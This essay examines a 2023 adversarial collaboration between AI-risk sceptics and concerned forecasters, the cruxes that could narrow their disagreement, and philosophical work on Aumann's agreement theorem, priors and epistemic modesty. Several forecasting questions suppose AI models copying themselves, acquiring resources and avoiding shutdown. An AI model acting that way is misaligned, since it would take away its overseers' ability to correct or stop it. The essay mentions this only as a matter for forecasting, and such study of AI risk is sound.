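Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk, or that too few of the experts could argue it well. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up that tested this in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

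The researchers recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all given AI-caused extinction a probability below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the researchers expected them to give a probability above 10%.

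Over eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. All of them forecast whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is narrower than Ord's definition, since it would not count a permanent AI dictatorship over a billion fairly prosperous people.

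| | Concerned, start | Concerned, end | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. In log-odds it shrank by only 8%, from 5.81 to 5.34. The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still 208 times at the end.

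Even this small change was not entirely due to arguments from the other side. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to discuss the risks. Only one of the six cited something that sounds like a point from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another's rose only because of a typing error in the original.

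*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, is the version of the research published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. It covers two studies, and its abstract states more bluntly that neither group changed its long-term risk estimates.

The researchers chose people for their disagreement, so the size of the gap doesn't show how far apart experts and forecasters are in general. The recruitment may also have made participants less likely to change their forecasts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested the first concerned participants, and the researchers wanted people who could present the concerned view clearly. Someone known as a good advocate for a view has probably already heard and rejected the usual objections. People in the same network may also have learned their views from the same few sources, so their forecasts may not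 be fully independent.

Small changes of mind are also common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. About 34% of the scholars surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, though many came to understand in more detail when it held. These scholars could run experiments together, which is impossible for questions about the year 2100.

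### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the two sides had not understood each other or had not spent enough time on the arguments.

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The researchers compared each group's account of its opponents with what the opponents had written, and the two mostly matched. Both groups said, for example, that the sceptics thought that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be very hard, and that the case for alarm was mostly theoretical. Both also said that the concerned group considered alignment an unsolved technical problem and expected competition to make developers careless.

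A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' account of their opponents' views left out the concerned group's argument that *avoiding* extinction would require many things to go right. Soares made the same objection to Carlsmith's six premises, and it directly answers the sceptics' own argument about the number of steps. The sceptics may have missed this important argument, or they may have understood it and not ranked it among the best three.

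The project also did more to teach the sceptics about AI risk than to teach the concerned group about forecasting. Before the debate, the researchers asked the sceptics to read Karnofsky's series on why this could be the most important century, and most sceptics attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The concerned group had no comparable course in how superforecasters think. The project is therefore fairly good evidence that more exposure to the arguments for AI risk would not change the sceptics' minds, but weaker evidence that learning more about forecasting would not change the concerned group's.

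### How to measure a crux

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should be able to name events that would bring their views closer together. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change how likely someone thought the main claim was. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour.

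An event might change someone's mind completely but have almost no chance of happening, so the researchers wanted to know how much each person could *expect* to learn. Write U for the main claim, here that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and C for the crux. The *value of information* is

VOI = P(C) × K(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × K(P(U | not-C), P(U))

where K measures how far a new credence q is from an old credence p:

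K(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

K is zero if the credence stays the same and grows as q moves away from p. For instance, suppose Ruth gives U a probability of 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will try to copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her credence in U to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The two values of K are 0.01835 and 0.00615, so

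VOI = 0.35 × 0.01835 + 0.65 × 0.00615 = 0.0104

The most informative question possible would be U itself, since its answer would move her to 0% or 100%. For someone starting at 20%, that question would have a value of 0.500, so the crux is worth about 2% of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues use these numbers in their example, and a crux this strong would rank among the concerned group's best.

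The *value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people can expect to be once they know the answer. It starts from a measure of their disagreement. If their credences are a and b, this is

D(a, b) = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)

The value of discrimination is two people's disagreement today, D, minus the average D after the crux resolves. It is positive if they can expect to disagree less and negative if they can expect to disagree more. Taking the average requires a single probability for the crux, which the researchers calculate from the geometric mean of the two people's odds.

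The next table applies this to two participants, Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group (both names are aliases). The crux is whether the testing organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to replicate by themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Blake gives this a probability of 15% and Yael 31.5%, which combine to 22.2%.

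| | Combined probability | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.13 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 22.2% | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.60 |
| If it doesn't | 77.8% | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.92 |

The average D afterwards is 1.07, about 5% lower than today. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

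Yael doesn't expect to change her mind on average, because at her own probability of 31.5% for the crux, her two possible future credences average 22.9%, which is her credence today. The measure predicts that she will move towards Blake because it is calculated partly from his view that METR probably won't find these abilities. With a convergent crux of this kind, whoever is wrong about the near future has to move towards the other person's view of the distant future.

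### What 2030 could settle

The METR question was the best near-term crux for reducing disagreement. Its quick and detailed versions together ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, while the next question ranked first for only seven. But it would reduce the typical pair's disagreement by only about 5%.

Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case where METR doesn't find these abilities. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR did find them, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that. The median concerned participant thought there was a 25% chance, and would lower their risk estimate from 25% to about 23% if METR didn't find them.

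The sceptics' very low numbers limit how much any crux can be expected to change their minds. Someone who gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1% can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%. The participants also considered each crux separately. Several alarming events together might move a sceptic much further than any one of them, so the 5% is not a limit on what everyone could learn by 2030.

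Six questions had no value of information for the median member of either group. Most participants would have changed their estimates of extinction risk little or not at all, whatever the answers, although people often argue about such questions as if they bore on that risk. The six included whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030, whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release, and whether AI would divide Democrats from Republicans.

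Each group would learn most from the views of people on its own side. The best question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. The concerned group's best near-term question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

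This second question was the most likely to increase disagreement between the groups. For the median pair, expected disagreement rises by about 10%. Both people think the researchers probably won't change their minds, and if they don't, the concerned person becomes slightly more worried while the sceptic's view stays the same.

Sometimes people on the same side disagreed about what an event would mean. Participants forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, far faster than any growth on record. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe by 2100 more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw the growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others saw it as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

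### The same people over a thousand years

The third explanation was that the groups disagreed about the long term. They differed far less about what AI might eventually do. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100.

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population through misuse or misalignment, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The next table shows how the gap changes with a less extreme outcome and a later deadline.

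| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 5.34 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31.0 | 3.84 |
| Any of the broader set of bad outcomes, by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 1.88 |
| Any of the broader set within a thousand years | 40% | 30% | 10.0 | 0.44 |

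On the log-odds scale, about 65% of the gap disappears between the first row and the third, where only the definition of the outcome changes. Another 27% disappears when the deadline moves from 2100 to 3023. The remaining 8% is a factor of 1.6 in odds. By this measure, definition and timing account for nearly all of the dispute.

In percentage points, however, broadening the outcome widens the gap between the two groups from about 20 points to 27, and only the later deadline narrows it. Percentage points are the right measure for someone deciding how much to spend on AI safety this century, and by that measure the two groups disagree as much as ever.

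Dividing the thousand years into three periods shows the difference in timing. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of a bad outcome before 2100, 3% in the following century, and 1% in the eight centuries after that. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20% for the same periods. Their 20% works out at about 3% a century, so they too expect the danger to fall eventually, but only after 2200.

The two groups may have different events in mind even when their totals are similar. For the period up to 2100, the concerned group gave 12% to AI intentionally causing human extinction, compared with the sceptics' 0.02%. But the sceptics gave 4% to people misusing AI in ways that badly reduce well-being, compared with the concerned group's 2%. Much of the agreement may therefore be between people who fear extinction by AI and people who fear a long period of misery caused by humans. It is also unclear how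 much thought anyone can put into the year 3023, and a figure of 30% or 40% may be what a cautious person says when almost anything could happen.

The groups gave very different dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future and have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Not everyone regarded AI displacing humans in this way as bad.

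Both groups expected AI to beat people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about how much this would change the world. The sceptics thought humans would still be in charge three centuries later. They argued that the remaining tasks could be very important and hard to automate, as the last few problems with self-driving cars have been. They also thought that physical skills would lag behind mental ones, and that an AI would need physical skills to gain control of resources. The sceptics gave a 20% probability to people developing powerful AI by 2100 but not using it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision, while the concerned group gave this 4%.

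### How the early forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions that had known answers by 2025. But the two groups made different mistakes. The next table shows the average probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

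| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. Their median date for a gold medal was 2035, while the experts' was 2030. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million, and the experts' was 0.60 million.

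The AI results give only limited reason to move towards the experts' estimates of extinction risk. On each of the four AI questions, the experts had given the actual result between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters had. But all four results reflect the same rapid progress in AI, so they aren't four independent pieces of evidence. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions was also almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk.

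Good results on such tests do little to settle the disagreement, partly because the sceptics in the 2023 project already expected AI to do nearly all mental work by the end of the century. They doubted that this would lead to extinction, and a gold medal in mathematics isn't direct evidence about that.

### Slow change and long arguments

The fourth explanation was that the groups had different views of the world, not just of AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction improbable. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. These are the rival reference classes that gave Freitas-Groff very different starting points.

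The groups also differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Both gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that a panel chosen by the concerned group would accept. If this happened, the median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Sceptics had little reason to change their estimates, since these were already close to zero and the concerned group would choose the panel.

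Readers of the institute's summary argued about whether the sceptics were wise to distrust long arguments. One pointed out that the sceptics could simply appeal to history, in which no technology has wiped out humanity. Anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, and the explanation will usually be long. The concerned group may therefore have relied on long arguments because of the position it was defending, not because it especially liked them.

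Another reader accepted this but didn't think it was a defence, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. The reader thought it was strong evidence against such an argument if it couldn't persuade intelligent people with a good forecasting record to give a probability of even 1% or 2%. The reader also suspected that people who work on AI safety have more reason to be biased than superforecasters, who would lose little by admitting a mistake, because if the AI safety workers are right, they are among the most important people in history.

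The 38 resolved questions provide some evidence for both sides. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend. That supports starting from the past and requiring a strong argument before predicting a sudden break. But many of those questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. On AI, where change was fast, the superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to what happened. Their caution seems sound in general, but it may have led them to underestimate AI progress.

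None of this shows that the concerned group's long arguments are right. The sceptics could have been wrong about the speed of progress but right that most stories about machines taking over fail at a later step. It would help to know whether the concerned participants trust arguments of this length on other subjects. If they accept them only on AI, as one of the readers suspected, their trust looks more like attachment to a conclusion.

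### The institute's panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026 the panel answered questions about risks, and superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts to harm short of a global catastrophe, the reverse of the usual order. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% probability to AI causing an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the public gave 35%. The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction evidently don't come from a belief that AI is harmless.

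The panel also estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within a five-year period. The institute asked for separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
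| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The odds for 2100 are 5.4 times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. In 2022, the experts' odds on the same kind of catastrophe were 6.3 times the superforecasters'. Different expectations about the next few years could therefore produce a gap nearly that large, even if everyone agreed about how dangerous each kind of AI would be. They probably don't explain all of the gap between the two groups, because the tournament's experts and superforecasters also disagreed about dangers other than AI.

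This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2023 finding that near-term cruxes explain little. The panel's rapid case describes an enormous change, including machines as good as the best people at physical work, whereas most of the cruxes were much smaller events. The outcome is also different, which matters because in 2023 the two groups' odds were much further apart on existential catastrophe than on outcomes that leave many people alive.

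Both experts and superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this because the models were already public. Even a restriction that did count might not bring the two sides closer on extinction. Compulsory testing before release is a similar kind of government action, and it was one of the six cruxes that had no value for the median participant in 2023.

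The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the experts gave 9% and the superforecasters 1%. Most of the cruxes from the collaboration resolve then too, though people may dispute the answers. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that one requirement in the METR question would be much harder to meet than the others for a leading model that runs only on specialised hardware. METR could report the alarming abilities at any time before the deadline, but the groups expect to move closer together mainly if it doesn't find them, and nobody can know that until the end of 2030.

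## What learning of a disagreement should do to one's own number

By the end of the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics and the people worried about AI knew each other's numbers and arguments but still disagreed nearly as much as before. Whether they should have moved closer is a separate question. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that, under certain assumptions, people who know each other's credences can't go on disagreeing.

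### Aumann's theorem

Aumann assumed that both people revise their credences by Bayes' theorem and that they have a *common prior*, so they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information. He also assumed that their current credences are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Under these conditions the two credences must be equal, even if neither person knows what evidence the other has.

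*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) sets out the short proof for high-school students. Ruth's and Omar's common knowledge leaves open a set of possible situations. If it is common knowledge that Ruth's credence is 50%, it must be 50% in every one of those situations. Someone with the same prior who knew only the common knowledge would average over them and also say 50%. But if it is also common knowledge that Omar's credence is 10%, the same reasoning shows that this person would say 10%, and one prior and one body of information cannot give both answers.

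In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed how two people can reach agreement by taking turns stating their credences, with each updating on what the other has said. If there are finitely many possibilities, they agree after finitely many steps.

Suppose a dealer draws one of nine cards numbered 1 to 9. Ruth learns only which group it is in: 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Omar also learns only the card's group, but his groups are 1–4, 5–8 and 9 alone. Each knows how the cards are grouped for the other. The claim they are judging is that the card is a 3 or a 4. The card is actually the 1.

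| Speaker | Credence | What the other person can infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 33% | The card isn't 7, 8 or 9, or she would have said 0%. |
| Omar | 50% | The card is 1, 2, 3 or 4. If he had learned "5–8", he would now know it was 5 or 6 and would have said 0%. |
| Ruth | 33% | The card isn't 4. If she had learned "4–6", she would now know it was the 4 and would have said 100%. |
| Omar | 33% | They agree. |

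Omar adopts Ruth's number, and she never moves towards his. He is persuaded when she repeats 33%, because in other circumstances she would have changed it. Omar and Ruth each treat the other's number as a clue to what the other has seen. A review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* contrasts this with haggling, where two people start at 10% and 90% and meet somewhere in between.

Even people who already agree may have to change their probabilities when they learn that they agree. In one of the review's examples, a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Somebody tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss, chosen at random, and neither knows which toss the other saw. If both saw heads, each gives 90% to the coin favouring heads. After hearing Abigail's 90%, Benjamin should say 94%. If they then learned they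 had seen different tosses, both should say 99%, but if they had seen the same toss, both should say 90%.

A conversation between perfect reasoners can also look odd. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct one in which two people agree on 25% for four statements and then jump to 75%. They prove that any finite series of credences could come from rational people with a common prior, unless one person claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. So nobody could show from the forecasts alone that the participants in the 2023 project were irrational.

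But long disagreements should be rare. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how many messages two people need before their credences are probably within some small distance ε of each other. Suppose Ruth has just announced a credence. On average, Omar's next credence should equal hers, so the average of his squared credence exceeds the average of hers by the average squared gap between them. If there is a probability of at least δ that the gap is more than ε, this increase is at least δε². A squared probability can't exceed 1, so the number of such messages is at most

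1/(δε²)

To have a 90% chance of agreeing within ten percentage points, they need at most 1,000 messages. This limit doesn't depend on how much each person knows, and a version with two-bit messages needs a number of the same order.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. If two people each roll a fair die in private, each gives a probability of 1 in 6 that the numbers match. They already agree and would learn nothing by exchanging probabilities, but they would know the answer if they told each other their rolls. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that people who nearly agree are also nearly right if their information is, in a precise sense, substitutable. The two rolls are not substitutes, because knowing only one of them doesn't change the probability of a match.

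### Which condition fails

Disagreements about the far future don't behave as the theorem requires. Aaronson imagines that Bob gives a 5% chance to useful quantum computers by 2050 and that Alice, having heard this, says 90%. She should expect Bob's next figure to average 90%. If she expected a lower average, she would be assuming he knew something that should already have lowered her own figure. Likewise, if Tomasik knew of Stafforini's 10% for colonisation of the galaxy and still said 50%, he should have expected Stafforini's next figure to average 50%. Stafforini's next figure was 15%, and almost anyone could have predicted that it would be below 50%.

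The credences on their lists are hardly common knowledge, because neither man says whether his latest number takes account of the other's. But that can't explain every lasting disagreement, because *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) collects results showing that conditions much weaker than common knowledge are enough for agreement. If Ruth thinks there is a 5% chance that she has misunderstood Omar or that he is insincere, this can shift her credence by at most five percentage points. The two groups in the 2023 project ended about 20 points apart after weeks of discussion.

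People also can't do the calculations. Nobody who hears a 15% probability of settling the galaxy can list everything the speaker might have seen and work out which observations would have led to that number. Aaronson gives a method for reasoners with limited computing power, but the time it takes grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and 1/ε⁶ alone is a million when ε, the accuracy, is ten percentage points. Cowen and Hanson answer that people who know they calculate badly have a further reason to listen, since another person's estimate comes from a separate attempt at the same problem.

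A common prior may not be enough either. Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's proof needs the two people to have common knowledge of their shared prior and of the fact that both update on it correctly. Two scientists with the same training might share a prior without being sure that they do. Lederman constructs six examples in which people with the same prior and common knowledge of each other's credences still disagree.

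Aumann's agreement theorem assumes a common prior, and that assumption fails most plainly for long-run questions. MacAskill and Ord openly disagreed about which prior to use for the most influential century, and the two groups in the 2023 project started from different reference classes. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on whether reasonable people can have different priors.

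### Whether priors may differ

Suppose Ruth says that she and Omar just started with different priors. Aaronson asks why their priors differ. If the reason is their friends or teachers, then they presumably had the same prior before they met those people, and what they call different priors are the results of different experiences. Tracing the difference back far enough leads to their genes, and Ruth might wonder how far to trust an opinion that she would not hold if her genes were different.

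Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, turns this worry into an argument. He asks each person to imagine a time before they had any prior, when they could still wonder which one they would get. Their credences at that imagined time are a *pre-prior*, q. According to his condition of *pre-rationality*, a person's actual prior p for an event E should be what the pre-prior implies once they learn who received which prior:

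q(E | the priors everyone received) = p(E)

Suppose a coin toss unrelated to the galaxy's future gave Ruth a prior of 50% for settlement of the galaxy and gave Omar 10%. If the coin had landed the other way, they would have received each other's priors, but settlement would be just as probable. Ruth's pre-prior must therefore give settlement the same probability in both cases. But the condition requires that probability to be 50% in one case and 10% in the other, so she can't keep her 50% if she accepts that an unrelated coin toss assigned their priors.

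She can keep her high prior only by disputing where the two priors came from. She would have to believe that she would have been given a high prior only in circumstances that made settlement more probable, and that she learns nothing from Omar's prior once she knows her own. Hanson thinks ordinary science gives little support to such beliefs. Siblings inherit genes for optimism, if they exist, at random, so whether she has them doesn't depend on how the future will turn out. If her education taught her more than Omar's taught him, that is a difference in information, which the theorem already covers.

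Hanson's argument doesn't determine which number Ruth and Omar should share. It also depends on an imaginary standpoint from which a person judges their own starting point, and judging from there also requires credences. Someone can reply that all reasoning has to start somewhere, and that nobody can wait to use their prior until an unbiased process has validated it. This reply is harder to accept when the disagreement is about something specific. For example, few people would still firmly believe that fleas sing after learning that an experimenter had implanted the belief.

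The economist Stephen Morris defended differing priors in 1995. The argument he thought was perhaps the most compelling was that people with a common prior could not publicly disagree about anything, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. An economist who assumes a common prior will therefore fail to explain important features of the world. Economists' usual account of rationality also supports Morris, because it requires each person's beliefs and choices to fit together but doesn't require different people's beliefs to match. Lederman's examples weaken the argument from public disagreement, since people could share a prior and still disagree. Even if Morris is right about how people behave, Hanson can reply that they are making a mistake.

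Cowen and Hanson ask whether people follow the standards they apply to others, leaving aside which priors are rational. They think people typically disagree because each starts with a prior that they reason better than others, though they would criticise anyone else for having such a prior. They cite a survey in which 94% of professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. They call such disagreements dishonest, meaning that people deceive themselves rather than lie.

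This accusation fits some arguments about the far future, such as the AI debate, where people on each side suspect the other of bias and seldom mention their own. The accusation fits MacAskill and Ord much less well, since each stated his prior, pointed out problems with the other's and changed something in response. Someone who says "I start from a different prior, and yours is no less reasonable" isn't dishonest in Cowen and Hanson's sense, even if Hanson's other argument shows that they are mistaken.

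### Whether evidence permits more than one credence

Philosophers discuss a similar question without the economists' models. Roger White defends the *Uniqueness Thesis*, the view that a body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude to any claim. *Permissivists* think two people could respond differently to the same evidence and both be fully rational.

White's main argument is that permissivism would make a person's opinion arbitrary. Suppose Omar believes that the evidence about the galaxy permits both 10% and 50%. Then taking a pill that gave him one of these credences at random would have been no worse than studying the evidence. If so, it is hard to see why he should rely on the number he happens to have.

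Permissivists answer that Omar didn't choose 10% at random, because it is right by his standards for weighing evidence, such as how much to trust simple theories or long arguments. Others add that people have to balance believing truths against avoiding errors, and that more than one balance is rational. But if Omar thinks Ruth's standards are just as likely to lead to the truth, he has a reason to move towards her credence, even though his original one was permissible.

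Permissivism is most plausible where evidence is sparse. Almost everyone would agree that there is less room for different opinions about a coin after a thousand tosses than about life in the galaxy, when we have found life on one planet and no sign of it elsewhere. But under White's thesis, the one rational attitude doesn't have to be a precise number. Evidence about the galaxy might require everyone to have the same vague credence.

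### How far to move towards an equal

David Christensen imagines two friends who each divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 a person and the other gets $45, and over the years they have been right equally often. He argues that each should become much less confident in their own answer. On Adam Elga's more general *equal weight* view, if Ruth judged beforehand that she and Omar were equally likely to be right in a dispute of this kind, she should still think so after they disagree, unless she has an independent reason to change her mind.

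Elga argues that people who favour their own answers in disagreements can come to think they are better judges without any outside evidence. Suppose Ruth does this in each of a hundred disagreements with Omar and never checks who was right. She would conclude that she had been right more often than he had, and so that she was the better judge.

Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose that evidence supports 10%, and that Omar reasoned well and reached 10% while Ruth made a mistake and reached 50%. If both move to about 30%, Omar ends up further from what the evidence supports because of Ruth's mistake. Kelly thinks each person should add the disagreement to the evidence they already had, so Omar should move less than Ruth. Elga's side can reply that Omar doesn't know he is the one who reasoned well, and that Ruth feels just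 as sure. But a rule can be correct even if people can't always tell whether they are following it.

The two sides disagree less when many people are involved. Kelly accepts that if a large number of able people independently reached the same answer, their agreement could outweigh almost anything one person saw in the original evidence.

On Elga's view, people in the disputes described here have less reason to change their probabilities than it seems. He thinks that on a messy subject, people often disagree about so many related questions that they never had grounds to consider each other equals on it. Tomasik and Stafforini disagree about consciousness, the objectivity of morals and which machines could suffer. If Stafforini set these disagreements aside, he might have no opinion left about which of them was the better judge of suffering in space. They disagree about fewer questions related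 to a singleton or the settlement of the galaxy, so they have more reason to move toward each other's probabilities on those topics.

### Keeping two numbers

A person can keep their own reading of the arguments separate from their *all-things-considered* credence, which also accounts for what other informed people think. Ruth might find an argument for 50% convincing, notice that most people who have studied it say 10%, and bet as if the probability were 20%. She can honestly publish either 50% or 20% if she says which kind of estimate it is.

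Tomasik explains in a footnote why he gives the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics 40% credence. His main reason is that almost everyone he knows of who has written about it accepts it, and he names eight people, including Aaronson and the physicists Sean Carroll and David Deutsch. He also gives a secondary reason of his own, that the interpretation adds nothing to the mathematics, unlike some rivals. He remains confused about parts of it and thinks something radically different may be true. Because his 40% largely reflects other people's opinions, someone who treated it as further evidence for many worlds, on top of those eight opinions, would be counting the same people twice.

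Stafforini's 2015 list is much closer to a record of his own reading of the evidence, at least where he disagreed with Tomasik. He left his figure for the Rare Earth hypothesis unchanged even after deciding that Tomasik's higher figure was probably closer to the truth, so his all-things-considered credence was presumably higher than the figure he published.

Issa Rice designed a version of the same list, *Summary of my beliefs*, that would make this explicit. It has separate columns for the "inside view probability" and the "probability after social update", plus columns for confidence and comments. Rice has not filled in any of the 36 rows.

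A probability that a researcher has already adjusted for a colleague's opinion can mislead readers who take it for the researcher's own reading of the evidence. Suppose Ruth's own reading gives 50%, which she publishes, and Omar's gives 10%. Omar averages the log-odds of the two, gets 25%, and publishes that. A reader who takes the 25% for Omar's own reading and averages its log-odds with Ruth's gets 37%, unknowingly giving Ruth's opinion three times the weight of Omar's.

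### The case for modesty

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about effective altruism, argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that people should act on the second kind of number and give their own reading almost no special weight. He compares people to thermometers. If several of the same quality give different temperatures, nobody favours their own, and the average is usually more accurate than any single reading. People who know more or have a better record are like better thermometers, so everyone should give their views more weight, including those who disagree with them.

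One objection is that modesty would stop people from thinking for themselves, leaving the group with nothing new to average. Researchers can largely avoid this by keeping two numbers, which lets them develop an unpopular argument while betting on the consensus. Another objection is that modesty may undermine itself, because many philosophers reject strong deference, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and become less modest.

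The more serious problem in forecasting the far future is that the instruments are not independent. If the errors of n people in log-odds are equally large and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, ten people are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no crowd, however large, is worth more than two. The length of a list such as Aird's database therefore says little about how much evidence it contains.

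Those who publish numbers are also self-selected. Suppose that among 100 people who understand the arguments, 20 put some risk at 10% and 80 put it at 1%. Half of the first group write about it, but only one in twenty of the second do, because they consider the danger remote. A reader would find ten estimates of 10% and four of 1%, which average 7.4%, while the average for all 100 people is 2.8%. Tomasik's eight authors may be self-selected in this way, since people who find many worlds exciting have more reason to write about it.

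Lewis could reply that these are reasons to defer more carefully, by looking for people who reached their views separately and asking those who have not published. Open Philanthropy did something like this when it paid superforecasters to answer Carlsmith's questions. But correcting for copying and self-selection takes judgment, and someone who already thinks the worried people are biased will make a larger correction, so the original disagreement can continue as one about whose opinions to count.

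### Combining two numbers

The simplest way to combine several probabilities into one is to average them. A common alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging the log-odds. The table shows the results of both methods for Tomasik's and Stafforini's 2015 figures for settlement of the galaxy, and for the final medians for existential catastrophe in the 2023 project.

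| Credences | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 10% | 30% | 25% |
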